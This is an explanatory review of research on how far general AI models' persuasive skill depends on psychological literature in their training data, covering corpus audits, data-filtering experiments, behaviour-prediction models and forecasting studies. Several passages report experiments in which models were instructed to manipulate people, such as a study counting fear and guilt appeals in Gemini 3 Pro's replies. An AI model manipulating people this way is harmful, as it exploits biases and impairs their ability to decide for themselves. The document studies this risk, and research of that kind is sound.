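# Psychological Research and the Persuasive Power of General AI Models

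## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A general AI model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and can then write, answer questions and hold a conversation on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In experiments, text written by these models has changed people's beliefs and sometimes their behaviour. The models learn partly from the psychological literature, meaning published research on human thought, emotion and behaviour, including behavioural economics and consumer research. Some of this research is about persuasion. The question is how much the models' power to persuade depends on this literature, how well they apply it, and whether they are already more persuasive than professional marketers and campaigners.

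Suppose a cancer charity wants a short message for people who signed its pledge last spring, and tells a model to use commitment and social proof. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion by computer, traces both ideas to the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who condensed decades of studies into six principles of influence. Commitment (Cialdini's principle of consistency) is the drive to act in line with what one has already promised. Social proof is the tendency to follow other people when unsure what to do. The model might write: "In April you promised to stand with patients. Most of those who signed with you have now given. Will you join them?"

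A psychologist could label each sentence, but the labels would not show where the skill came from. Charities often send letters like this, and a model that had read thousands of them but no psychology might have written the same three lines. A model also doesn't seem to need the labels to write persuasively. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for short posts on behalf of cancer charities. They invited emotional language but named no psychological principle. Readers still gave slightly more in response to the model's posts than to posts by 16 students and graduates with academic training in behavioural science.

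### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Bozdag and colleagues use a narrower definition, from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, that requires an intentional effort. This requirement is hard to apply to software because researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Defining persuasion by its effect avoids that dispute.

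El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational from manipulative persuasion by how each works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair people's ability to decide for themselves. For example, a charity persuades rationally when it states what £20 buys and links to its audited accounts, but it manipulates people if it falsely claims that a donor will double every gift made before midnight.

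The social-proof line in the pledge message is harder to classify, even if it is true. El-Sayed and colleagues count statements about what most other people do as "social conformity pressure", which they class as a manipulative strategy. But the line is also evidence, because if most signatories paid, that is some reason to think the charity is sound. Under the last part of the definition, whether the line manipulates depends on the reader, who may weigh the fact or may simply feel watched. Longer exchanges usually mix evidence with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. Jones and Bergen doubt that the two can be sharply separated, because a persuader can mislead by selecting which true facts to present.

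Most experiments measure whether people changed and not how, so a finding that a model persuades does not show that it manipulates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so. When it was given only a hidden goal and forbidden to deceive, it used one in 8.8%. An AI judge counted the cues, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is wide. The more manipulative version was not detectably better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

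### How a general model is made and used

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer converts text into tokens, which are short chunks often just a few letters long, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that its predictions improve. The finished model keeps patterns from the text, such as which words follow which, basic facts, and the structure of a letter or a proof. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, stresses in its notice on model training that the model does not store the text like a database. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. The procedure does not label any page as psychology, so a journal article on social proof and a begging letter that uses it are both just text to predict. Some developers divide this work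 into further stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts after the main run. For the question of what text a model was trained on, all of these count as pretraining.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The model writes several answers to the same request, people rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. Developers also supply examples of good answers for the model to copy. Because human ratings are slow and costly, many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of people. Post-training can increase or limit a model's persuasiveness, because raters may favour answers that sound convincing, while safety training may teach the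 model to refuse a request for a manipulative letter.

Prompting happens after training ends. A prompt is the text that a user or a company gives the model, which may include a request, background facts, a role to play, or a few samples to imitate. It steers the answer but does not change the model itself. The charity's request is a strategy prompt, an instruction to use a named persuasion technique. Such a prompt can work only if the model already connects the name with a way of writing. A good result is therefore evidence that the model knows the technique, but not that it draws on this knowledge when nobody mentions the technique.

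### Where skill at influence could come from

A model could learn to persuade by reading research. Jones and Bergen observe that models are exposed to far more instruction on persuasion techniques than any one person is. A model that reads a paper on social proof could learn the principle and when it fails, for instance when readers are already sure of their opinions.

A model could also learn from examples of people persuading one another, such as adverts, sermons, sales calls and political speeches. Some examples record whether the persuasion worked. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and a user whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta". Bozdag and colleagues call the forum a naturally labelled dataset, since the text records which arguments worked. A model that learned from such threads could become persuasive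 even if its training data included no theory of why arguments persuade.

A developer can also train a model by rewarding it directly when its messages succeed. Jones and Bergen list signals that could be used for this, such as agreement in conversation or the click-through rate (the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it). This training could find techniques that no psychologist has described.

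These routes overlap. Copywriters read Cialdini and use his principles in their letters, which then appear among the examples. A model with no access to psychology papers would still be exposed to social proof secondhand, through every message that tells readers how many people have already signed up.

Deciding what counts as the research is a similar problem. Knowledge about persuasion comes from published studies, practitioners' handbooks and companies' private behavioural data. Handbooks, such as sales manuals and guides to writing appeals, simplify the studies and add untested techniques. The private data record which subject line, price or button got millions of customers to act. A retailer that trains a model on its own sales records may get a very persuasive model, but that would not be evidence about the effect of psychology journals. Developers' disclosures do not separate these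 sources. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions public web pages, licensed and private datasets and physical texts, and says that the company's crawler respects paywalls, but gives no breakdown by subject.

### Dependence, and the test that would measure it

Dependence is how much less persuasive a model would be if the psychological literature had been unavailable to it. The comparison is with a model that never existed, which makes dependence a counterfactual. As a formula:

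dependence = effect of the ordinary model − effect of the same model without the literature

If the ordinary model moves people by 10 points on some scale and its deprived twin moves them by 8, the dependence is 2 points, a fifth of the effect. If the twin also moves them by 10, the dependence is zero, even if the ordinary model could pass an exam in social psychology. The twin's training data leaves out the literature, but the literature still exists in the world, so the copywriters' letters stay in the data.

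In the ideal test, researchers would build both models with the same design, the same amount of training text (with other material filling the gap in the twin's), the same post-training and the same prompts. They would then assign people at random to one model or the other and compare how far each group moved. No published study appears to have done this for persuasion. The nearest template is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained matched models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. The filtered models knew much less of the dangerous material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

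That design is not straightforward to apply to persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which only a small set of documents contains, and fails on general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Nobody knows whether persuasive skill is more like precise knowledge or a general tendency. A filter could remove it if it consists of specific findings, but if it is closer to a feel for tone and timing, the model will learn it from ordinary text anyway and the twin will hardly differ. The filtered models could also still use the missing material when a prompt supplied it, so a twin with a search engine would soon regain access to what was removed. Post-training may also reduce the difference between the twins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested the effect of filtering out discussion of AI, found that the benefits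 of filtering diminished after post-training. A fair test would therefore compare finished models, in the form people use.

In the meantime, we have to rely on weaker evidence. Data audits can show whether a model's training data included the psychological literature, and knowledge tests can show whether the model learned it. Experiments with strategy prompts test whether telling a model to use a principle makes it more persuasive, but a null result is ambiguous because the principle may be useless or the model may already have been applying it. Contests with human professionals and trials on real customers measure how persuasive a finished model is, regardless of where its skill came from.

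A few experiments do change a model's training, but they add text, whereas the ideal test would remove it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model extra training on persuasive arguments and showed its writing to some of their 835 participants. This writing changed attitudes more than writing from the same model before the extra training. A final round that trained the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments had no significant further effect. The study was not preregistered, so its analysis was not publicly fixed in advance. More importantly, the added text consisted of arguments rather than research about arguments, so the result is evidence of learning by example.

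### How to read an effect

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people (the treatment group) read the model's appeal, and another 1,000 (the control group) read a neutral notice about the charity. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else. In the treatment group 120 people donate, or 12%, and in the control group 100 do, or 10%. The effect is the difference of 2 percentage points (pp). A press release might call the same result a 20% increase, since 12 is a fifth more than 10. Some studies, including the one by Akbulut and colleagues, instead report an odds ratio, which here is about 1.23 (120/880 divided by 100/900).

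The difference of two percentage points might also be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 pp, so the appeal may have had no effect. With 10,000 in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to roughly 1.1 to 2.9 pp.

Percentage points (pp) are also used for opinions measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If average support for a policy ends at 58 in the treatment group and 53 in the control group, the effect is 5 pp. That could mean everyone shifted by 5 points, or only one person in ten shifted by 50.

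An effect is also hard to interpret without knowing what it was compared with. Caffier and colleagues let each participant keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six charities, each with its own post. The average AI-written post drew 14.2% of the bonus and the average human-written post 12.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. In a second experiment, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a cash prize, the gap was 2.8 percentage points (13.3% against 10.5%). These figures measure the model's lead over particular human writers, but not how much either kind of post raised giving, because every participant saw appeals. Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with one-sided information cards, so their effects measure what conversation with the model added beyond reading one-sided information.

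An attitude outcome is what people say they think after persuasion, and a behaviour outcome is what they then do. The two can differ. In Akbulut and colleagues' health task, participants chose between two invented food supplements. The model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but there was no detectable difference in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from field experiments, which are randomized trials on real customers or users in the ordinary course of business.

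The ideal test would be expensive even if both models already existed, partly because it would need so many participants. Suppose the ordinary model raises donations from 10% to 12%, and a quarter of that gain depends on the psychological literature. The twin would then reach 11.5%. Researchers would need about 65,000 people for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that half-point gap.

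## How much psychological research is in training data

A model can depend on the psychological literature only if that literature, or something derived from it, was in its training data. Developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so the best evidence comes from open corpora, collections of text that anyone can download and inspect. In these corpora, psychology makes up a few per cent of the academic papers and, on a rough calculation, well under 1% of all the text, which is still billions of words.

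### Counting psychology on the web

Most large web datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) combines 101 snapshots of this archive. After removing duplicates, poor-quality pages and pages not in English, the team at the company Essential AI had 23.6 billion documents, or about 24 trillion tokens. They then used a small language model to label every document. One label is a subject code compatible with the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to shelve books. The first digit gives the broad subject (1 is philosophy and psychology) and the next two narrow it down. Psychology proper has the numbers 150 to 159.

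A researcher could measure psychology's share by adding up the tokens in every document whose code starts with 15 and dividing by the total. Hojel and colleagues did something similar for mathematics (code 51) and found that it makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. They also released a one-trillion-token sample already divided by the first two digits, so counting psychology there would mean measuring only one part. The dataset card for Essential AI's *Essential-Web* lists the fields needed for this query, but nobody appears to have published the result.

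The labels are good but not perfect, and small errors matter for a rare subject. On a random test set of 2,017 documents, the labelling model's agreement with reference labels for the first two digits was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If psychology made up 1% of documents, and the model found all of it but also mislabelled one in every 200 other documents as psychology, the measured share would be about 1.5%, and a third of the documents labelled psychology would be about something else.

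The Dewey system also spreads research relevant to persuasion across several classes. Social psychology is largely at 302, with the social sciences, and marketing and advertising are at 658 and 659, with business. A count of the 150s would therefore miss much of the consumer research and include work on child development or memory that has little to do with influence.

Essential-Web also labels each document by type, with options including "Academic/Research" and "Promotional/Advertisement". This second label could help to separate research on influence from attempts at it. A researcher could compare the number of academic pages on psychology with the number of adverts, though this would not show which of the two a model learned to persuade from.

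### Psychology among academic papers

The training data for several open models includes peS2o, a collection of about 40 million open-access papers drawn from S2ORC, the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes the roughly 6.25 million peS2o papers whose licences allow this use. Psychology is a field of study for 364,441 of them, or 5.8%. Medicine is a field for 39%, and business and economics, which would include much of the consumer research and behavioural economics, for about 3% each.

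These percentages overlap because a paper can have several fields. A study of depression, for example, might count as both medicine and psychology. The 6.25 million papers have about 9.25 million field labels in total. So 5.8% is the share of papers with psychology as at least one of their fields, and the share that is mainly psychology is probably lower.

For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI replaced peS2o with a larger collection of its own. Its crawler gathered 238 million PDFs, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. It followed website owners' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. The team then extracted the text and removed duplicates, poor-quality files and documents containing sensitive personal information, which left 108 million documents.

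The team sorted these PDFs into 24 topics, using a scheme from *Organize the Web* (2025). The topics are so broad that mathematics falls under science and technology. Psychology does not appear to have its own topic either, so its papers are probably spread among health, education and science. The team released its data, so other researchers could relabel the PDFs with a finer scheme.

A crawler that doesn't bypass paywalls can still collect a lot of psychological research. Many researchers post free versions of their papers in university repositories, and publishers usually leave the abstract, which states the main finding, outside the paywall. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026), in *SHARE*, describe CORE, a service that gathers papers from more than 14,500 repositories and other open sources. It holds 49.2 million full texts and 449 million records describing papers, about nine for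 every full text. An open corpus is therefore likely to contain far more summaries of research than complete papers.

*Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific corpus with about 251 billion tokens of books and 655 billion tokens of papers. The "Human & Social" category makes up 59.02% of the book tokens (148.43 billion) and 6.93% of the paper tokens (45.35 billion).

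This category is much wider than psychology, and also covers law, religion, literature, history, music and sport. Even the part that the researchers label as psychology includes the Dewey 130s, which cover parapsychology and the occult, so a guide to palm reading would count. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a collection of digitised books, uses a similarly broad library class, "Philosophy. Psychology. Religion", which apparently covers 11.58% of the volumes.

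The 655 billion tokens for papers also include 440 billion written by a language model. Qin and colleagues had the model rewrite many of the papers at greater length, spelling out the reasoning and explaining technical terms. The text originally extracted from the papers came to 280 billion tokens. If "Human & Social" made up the same share of that text, it would be about 19 billion tokens.

### The share of all training text

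Dividing 45.35 billion by the 24 trillion tokens of Essential-Web gives about 0.19%. This only gives a sense of scale, because the papers come from one corpus and the total from another. The table repeats the division for other collections.

| Collection | Tokens | Compared with 24 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers in *The Common Pile v0.1* (estimate) | 3 billion | 0.01% |
| "Human & Social" papers in Qin and colleagues, before expansion (estimate) | 19 billion | 0.08% |
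| The same category of papers, after expansion | 45 billion | 0.19% |
| The same category, papers and books together | 194 billion | 0.81% |
| Social science and humanities text in Gonçalves and colleagues (estimate) | 315 billion | 1.3% |

The estimate for psychology papers assumes 8,172 tokens per paper, the average for papers that Qin and colleagues cleaned but did not expand. It is low because it covers only openly licensed papers. The last row is far too high for psychology because it covers a corpus that includes 12 academic fields, of which psychology is one, as well as Wikipedia articles and old books. Gonçalves and colleagues are using this corpus to train a model only on the social sciences and humanities, and plan to go through it twice for a total of 630 billion tokens, or about 315 billion per pass. Psychological research is therefore probably a fraction of 1% of the text openly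 available for training.

Its share of what a model actually reads could be larger or smaller, because developers repeat some texts and leave out others:

share of training = (tokens in the collection × times repeated) ÷ all tokens the model reads

Olmo 3's main training run used a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Three billion tokens of psychology papers would be 0.05% of that mix if each paper appeared once, and 0.2% if each appeared four times.

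Developers can raise the share of a subject they care about well above its share of the web. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, but Qin and colleagues collected mathematical datasets and made them 8.5% of the training mix for their own base models. The Olmo 3 team also gave extra weight to science, mathematics and software, because small test models trained on such mixes did better on its benchmarks. No developer of a general model appears to have announced a similar increase for psychology.

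Even a small share of the training data can be enough to learn from. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 50 years to finish three billion tokens. A principle such as social proof takes only a paragraph to explain, though counting tokens is not enough to tell whether a model has learned it.

### What closed laboratories may hold

Companies that keep their training data private may have much more psychological research than the open corpora contain. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to some of its content for AI. The publisher Wiley also reported that year earning $23 million by licensing content to an unnamed technology company. Taylor & Francis publishes *Social Influence* and Wiley publishes *Psychology & Marketing*, both of which bear directly on persuasion. The publishers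 did not say in their public announcements how much of the licensed material was psychology.

Books are another source. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, bought and scanned millions of printed books, and used part of the combined collection for training. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, the evidence showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a large pirate library, to train its models. Neither ruling breaks the books down by subject, but collections this large almost certainly include standard psychology textbooks and bestsellers on influence, such as Cialdini's.

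A company may also hold books that it never uses for training, and outsiders can rarely check which ones it used. Hojel and colleagues observe that even developers who let others download their models rarely disclose what is in the training data, and that transparency is declining as datasets grow. Developers who keep their models closed can use most of the same open papers and add licensed material, so estimates from open corpora are more likely to be too low than too high for their models.

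### How findings spread beyond journals

In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius published an experiment on towel reuse in hotels. When a sign told guests that most other guests reused their towels, 44% did so, compared with 35% when the sign was about protecting the environment. Textbooks and popular books describe experiments like this, and marketing blogs turn them into advice, such as displaying how many customers a business has. A model's training data can therefore include explanations of the finding, as well as letters and adverts that use it, even if it doesn't include the original article.

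The figures from Qin and colleagues suggest that books are an important source of psychological research in training data. Papers have 2.6 times as many tokens as books in their corpus overall, but in the "Human & Social" category, books have more than three times as many tokens as papers. Not all of those books report research, since the category includes literature and history, but a count limited to journal articles would miss every textbook and popular account of psychology.

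The way developers clean web text also helps retellings survive. The Olmo 3 team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by deleting exact and near copies. Because that procedure compares wording rather than ideas, a thousand blogs that explain the towel experiment in their own words can all stay in the data, alongside one copy of the original article.

Quality filters may favour explanations too. The Olmo 3 team trained its filter to recognise good text using chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It then repeated the best-scoring web pages up to seven times in the training data. A filter like this probably gives a higher score to a clear explanation of social proof than to a sales page that uses it. If so, filtering would shift the training data from examples of persuasion towards descriptions of how persuasion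 works.

Explanations may also be easier for a model to learn from than research papers. Qin and colleagues gave small models extra training on text that was half scientific books and papers. When the scientific text was close to its original form, test scores were hardly better than with no added scientific text. When another model had first cleaned the text and expanded the papers with explanations, the average score rose by 1.36 points. The tests were mostly about science, mathematics and medicine, so the result may not apply to psychology. But it suggests that a model could learn more from a textbook's account of an experiment than from the article that first reported it.

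But retellings lose detail. A marketing blog may leave out the study's size, the conditions in which the effect appeared and any later failure to replicate it. A model that learns mainly from such sources might name a principle correctly but overstate how well it works.

This spread makes dependence harder to define and to measure. Qin and colleagues trained their base models without scientific books and papers, but the data still included 4.28 trillion tokens of web pages. Such a model could learn about social proof from blogs and encyclopedias. Researchers who removed only journal articles from the deprived twin's data might therefore find almost no loss of persuasiveness. If they also removed textbooks, popular books and web pages that explain the research, they might find a larger loss, but they would be measuring the value of a much wider body of text.

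## What models know about human behaviour and where the knowledge comes from

A model may not learn a finding that is in its training data, and it can learn about people from text unrelated to psychology. To find out where models' knowledge comes from, researchers have tested models on material that was and wasn't in their training data, removed whole subjects from that data, and added records of people's choices to it. They have also had models predict experimental results that could not have been in the training data.

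### Facts and skills

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's knowledge follows its training text. They used OLMo 2, a forerunner of Olmo 3, because its training text is public and searchable. For the "seen" questions, they sampled passages from the web pages and academic papers in that text and had another model write multiple-choice questions about them. The "unseen" questions were about events after 25 March 2025, too recent to be in OLMo 2's training text. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored 83% on the academic questions, 80% on the web questions and about 44% on the unseen ones.

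Part of that gap comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the unseen questions. Older knowledge is enough to answer some questions about recent events, such as which of four politicians won an election. To exclude these, the team asked three sizes of OLMo 2 each question 11 times, without the answer options, and dropped the question if any of the 33 answers was right. This left only questions that the models had failed. When the team kept every question, the largest model scored 42% on news quiz questions and 61% on Wikipedia questions about current events. The gap was still about 40 points for the quizzes, but only about 20 for the Wikipedia questions.

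Ye and colleagues also sorted the seen questions by how often their subject appears in the training text. The largest model scored 92% on the most frequently mentioned subjects and 68% on subjects mentioned exactly once, while the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 87% and 54%. A simple classifier using the smallest model's internal activity scored 84% on the rare subjects, which suggests that the model had stored more than it could express in its answers. The team counted exact names, so the training text may also mention some of the rare subjects in other words.

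Many web pages describe social proof, but the result of one experiment on donation envelopes may appear in only one paper. A model is therefore likely to know the principles of influence better than the detailed results.

Success in mathematics depended much less on having seen the material. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), the largest model solved 90% of the school problems in its training data and 88% of similar problems outside it. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found a similar contrast in older models. The models' answers followed the frequency of phrases in the training text most closely for trivia questions and hardly at all for translation.

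Persuasion probably involves both kinds of learning. A model cannot report that 44% of guests reused their towels in the towel experiment unless it has come across that fact. Writing a good appeal to hotel guests may be more like solving a new maths problem, which a model can do after practising on many others. If so, a model could do badly on a psychology exam and still write persuasively.

### What happens when researchers remove text

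O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological weapons is the closest template for the ideal test of dependence. It shows that filtering training data can remove a model's knowledge of one subject without harming its general abilities. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter filter deleted any document containing two or more terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous material when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not suffer. Most of the loss remained after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

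A model can score well on a knowledge test without having the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on their original exam, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A psychology exam would need the same check, especially because common sense is often enough to guess an experiment's result.

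Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version deleted whole documents, and another hid only the medical words and phrases. With the second method, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. When these models answered health questions in their own words, they were about ten times less likely to be correct.

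Rathi and Radford also estimated how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. It would need about one 7,000th as much as the filtered model if they had hidden individual words, and about one 30th if they had deleted whole documents. The difference shows how much a model can learn from passing mentions in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from stray quotations in English pages. Models can pick up psychology in the same way, from a sentence in a management article or a remark on a parenting forum.

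Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on psychological or persuasive text, and the results might well be different. The names of pathogens are rare outside biology, so a list of keywords finds most of the relevant documents. But three of Cialdini's principles, "commitment", "authority" and "liking", are everyday words, so searching for them would also return many unrelated documents.

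Text about other subjects also contains much evidence about how people behave. Novels, court reports and online arguments show people flattering, frightening and shaming one another, and often show whether it worked. A model could learn that people feel obliged to return favours from many stories in which somebody returns one, but it could not learn how to grow a virus from any number of novels. A filter strict enough to remove all this evidence would delete much of what people write about one another. The filtered model might then be less persuasive simply because it wrote worse, so the drop in persuasiveness would not measure how much psychological knowledge contributes.

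Models can also pick up research after training. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tested how well models take in new papers from ten fields, including psychology. In one test on computer science, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 stated a correct claim for 79% of the papers that were new to it when the prompt included the paper's abstract, compared with about 68% after extra training on the abstracts. A search engine could therefore restore some of the research that a filter had removed.

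### What records of behaviour add

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter general model, on the results of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, all written out as text. In one common type of experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which pays better. The text gives the instructions, followed by each choice and its outcome, and Centaur learns to predict the participant's next choice.

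Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments not in Psych-101. One of these replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another had three slot machines instead of two, and a third used logic problems. The table converts the models' scores into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made. Psychologists designed each of the specialised models for a particular kind of task.

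| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Without special training on behaviour, Llama almost matched the specialised models on new participants and easily beat the specialised slot-machine model when there were three machines. Seeing each participant's earlier choices helped, but Llama must have learned how to use them from its general training. Centaur scored higher, so that training had still left a lot to learn about how people choose.

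Psych-101 contains the raw records from published studies, which journal articles usually reduce to averages. Centaur learned from these examples of behaviour, so its success doesn't show how much a model gains from reading the articles. Most of the tasks also don't involve persuasion.

Critics have questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that it relied on patterns in the sequence of answers. For example, someone who has pressed J four times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task is. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. A model that followed this order would no longer have matched the participants' choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did on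 all four tasks. Given only the earlier choices, it still did better than those models on two. It did best with the original text, however, so it must have used some of the content.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) investigated this further with 14 smaller models trained on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but kept the layout and the choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and lowered their performance to below chance, so patterns in the choices cannot explain most of their success.

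But what the small models had learned did not transfer well. All 14 predicted choices in Psych-101 better than the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside that dataset. Larger models did better on the new experiments, and had already been better at predicting people before the extra training. This suggests that a model's broad knowledge of behaviour comes mainly from pretraining. What the much larger Centaur had learned did transfer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a small average improvement on tasks Centaur had not trained on (Cohen's d of 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium).

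The same paper found that the usual post-training consistently made models worse at predicting people's choices. An assistant such as ChatGPT may therefore predict behaviour less well than the pretrained model it came from. Post-training could still make it more persuasive, for example by teaching it to write clearly and answer objections.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than simulating a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur play whole games by itself, including one in which the better option changes partway through. In some runs Centaur never adapted to the change, even though it predicted real players' choices better than Llama did. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term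 memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Simulations can still be useful on tasks similar to those in the training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices on one such task to develop theories that also held for people. To plan a long sales conversation, a persuader would need a simulated customer who reacts realistically at every step, and these results give little reason to trust Centaur to do that.

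### Forecasting the results of experiments

A charity that could use a model to forecast how people would respond to an appeal could test a hundred drafts and send only the best. In 2024 Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested this kind of forecasting in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects, and asked GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, to answer as participants would after seeing each version of the material. They used the difference between its answers to the treatment and control versions as its forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

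GPT-4's training data may have included the results of some of these experiments, so the model could have reproduced them rather than predicted them. This problem, called memorization, affects any forecast of a published study. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90, so memorization cannot explain the model's success.

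However, this control does not show that the model could have made its forecasts without the psychological literature. New experiments often test variations on old ideas. A model that had read fifty papers on social proof could use them to forecast the result of an unpublished one. It might also do so from a general sense of how people react, acquired from novels and forums. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the same unpublished experiments to a model trained without the literature.

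Forecasts can also correlate highly with real effects but be the wrong size. Suppose three appeals raise donations by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model forecasts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is 1, and the charity would choose the best appeal, but it would expect three times as much extra money as it got. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) raises a further objection. Simulated answers can have the same average and spread as real ones and still give the wrong estimate of a message's effect.

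In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The predictions were 78% accurate, though memorization may have raised the score because the experiments were already published. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. The weakness on social norms matters for persuasion because social proof works through them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) and *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) address similar questions.

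### Telling sound findings from false ones

Many published findings in psychology fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A model that treated every published finding as true would predict many effects that don't exist, and might use techniques that don't work.

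In *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments* (2025), Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou had GPT-4 and two other models act as participants in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but the effects were usually larger than in people. Where the original researchers had found no effect, the models produced a significant one between 68% and 83% of the time. A marketer who tested ideas on simulated customers like these would probably conclude that many ineffective ideas work.

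The models here acted as participants and did not judge the research, so this was not a direct test of whether they can recognise a weak study. In 2020 the researchers Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a model to judge research, using the text of papers whose replication results were already known. It predicted whether other papers would replicate with 65% to 78% accuracy, about as well as markets in which scientists bet on the results. The wording of a paper therefore contains clues to whether its finding is sound. But this was a small specialised system that learned from labelled examples, and a general model may not detect the same clues unless asked to look for them.

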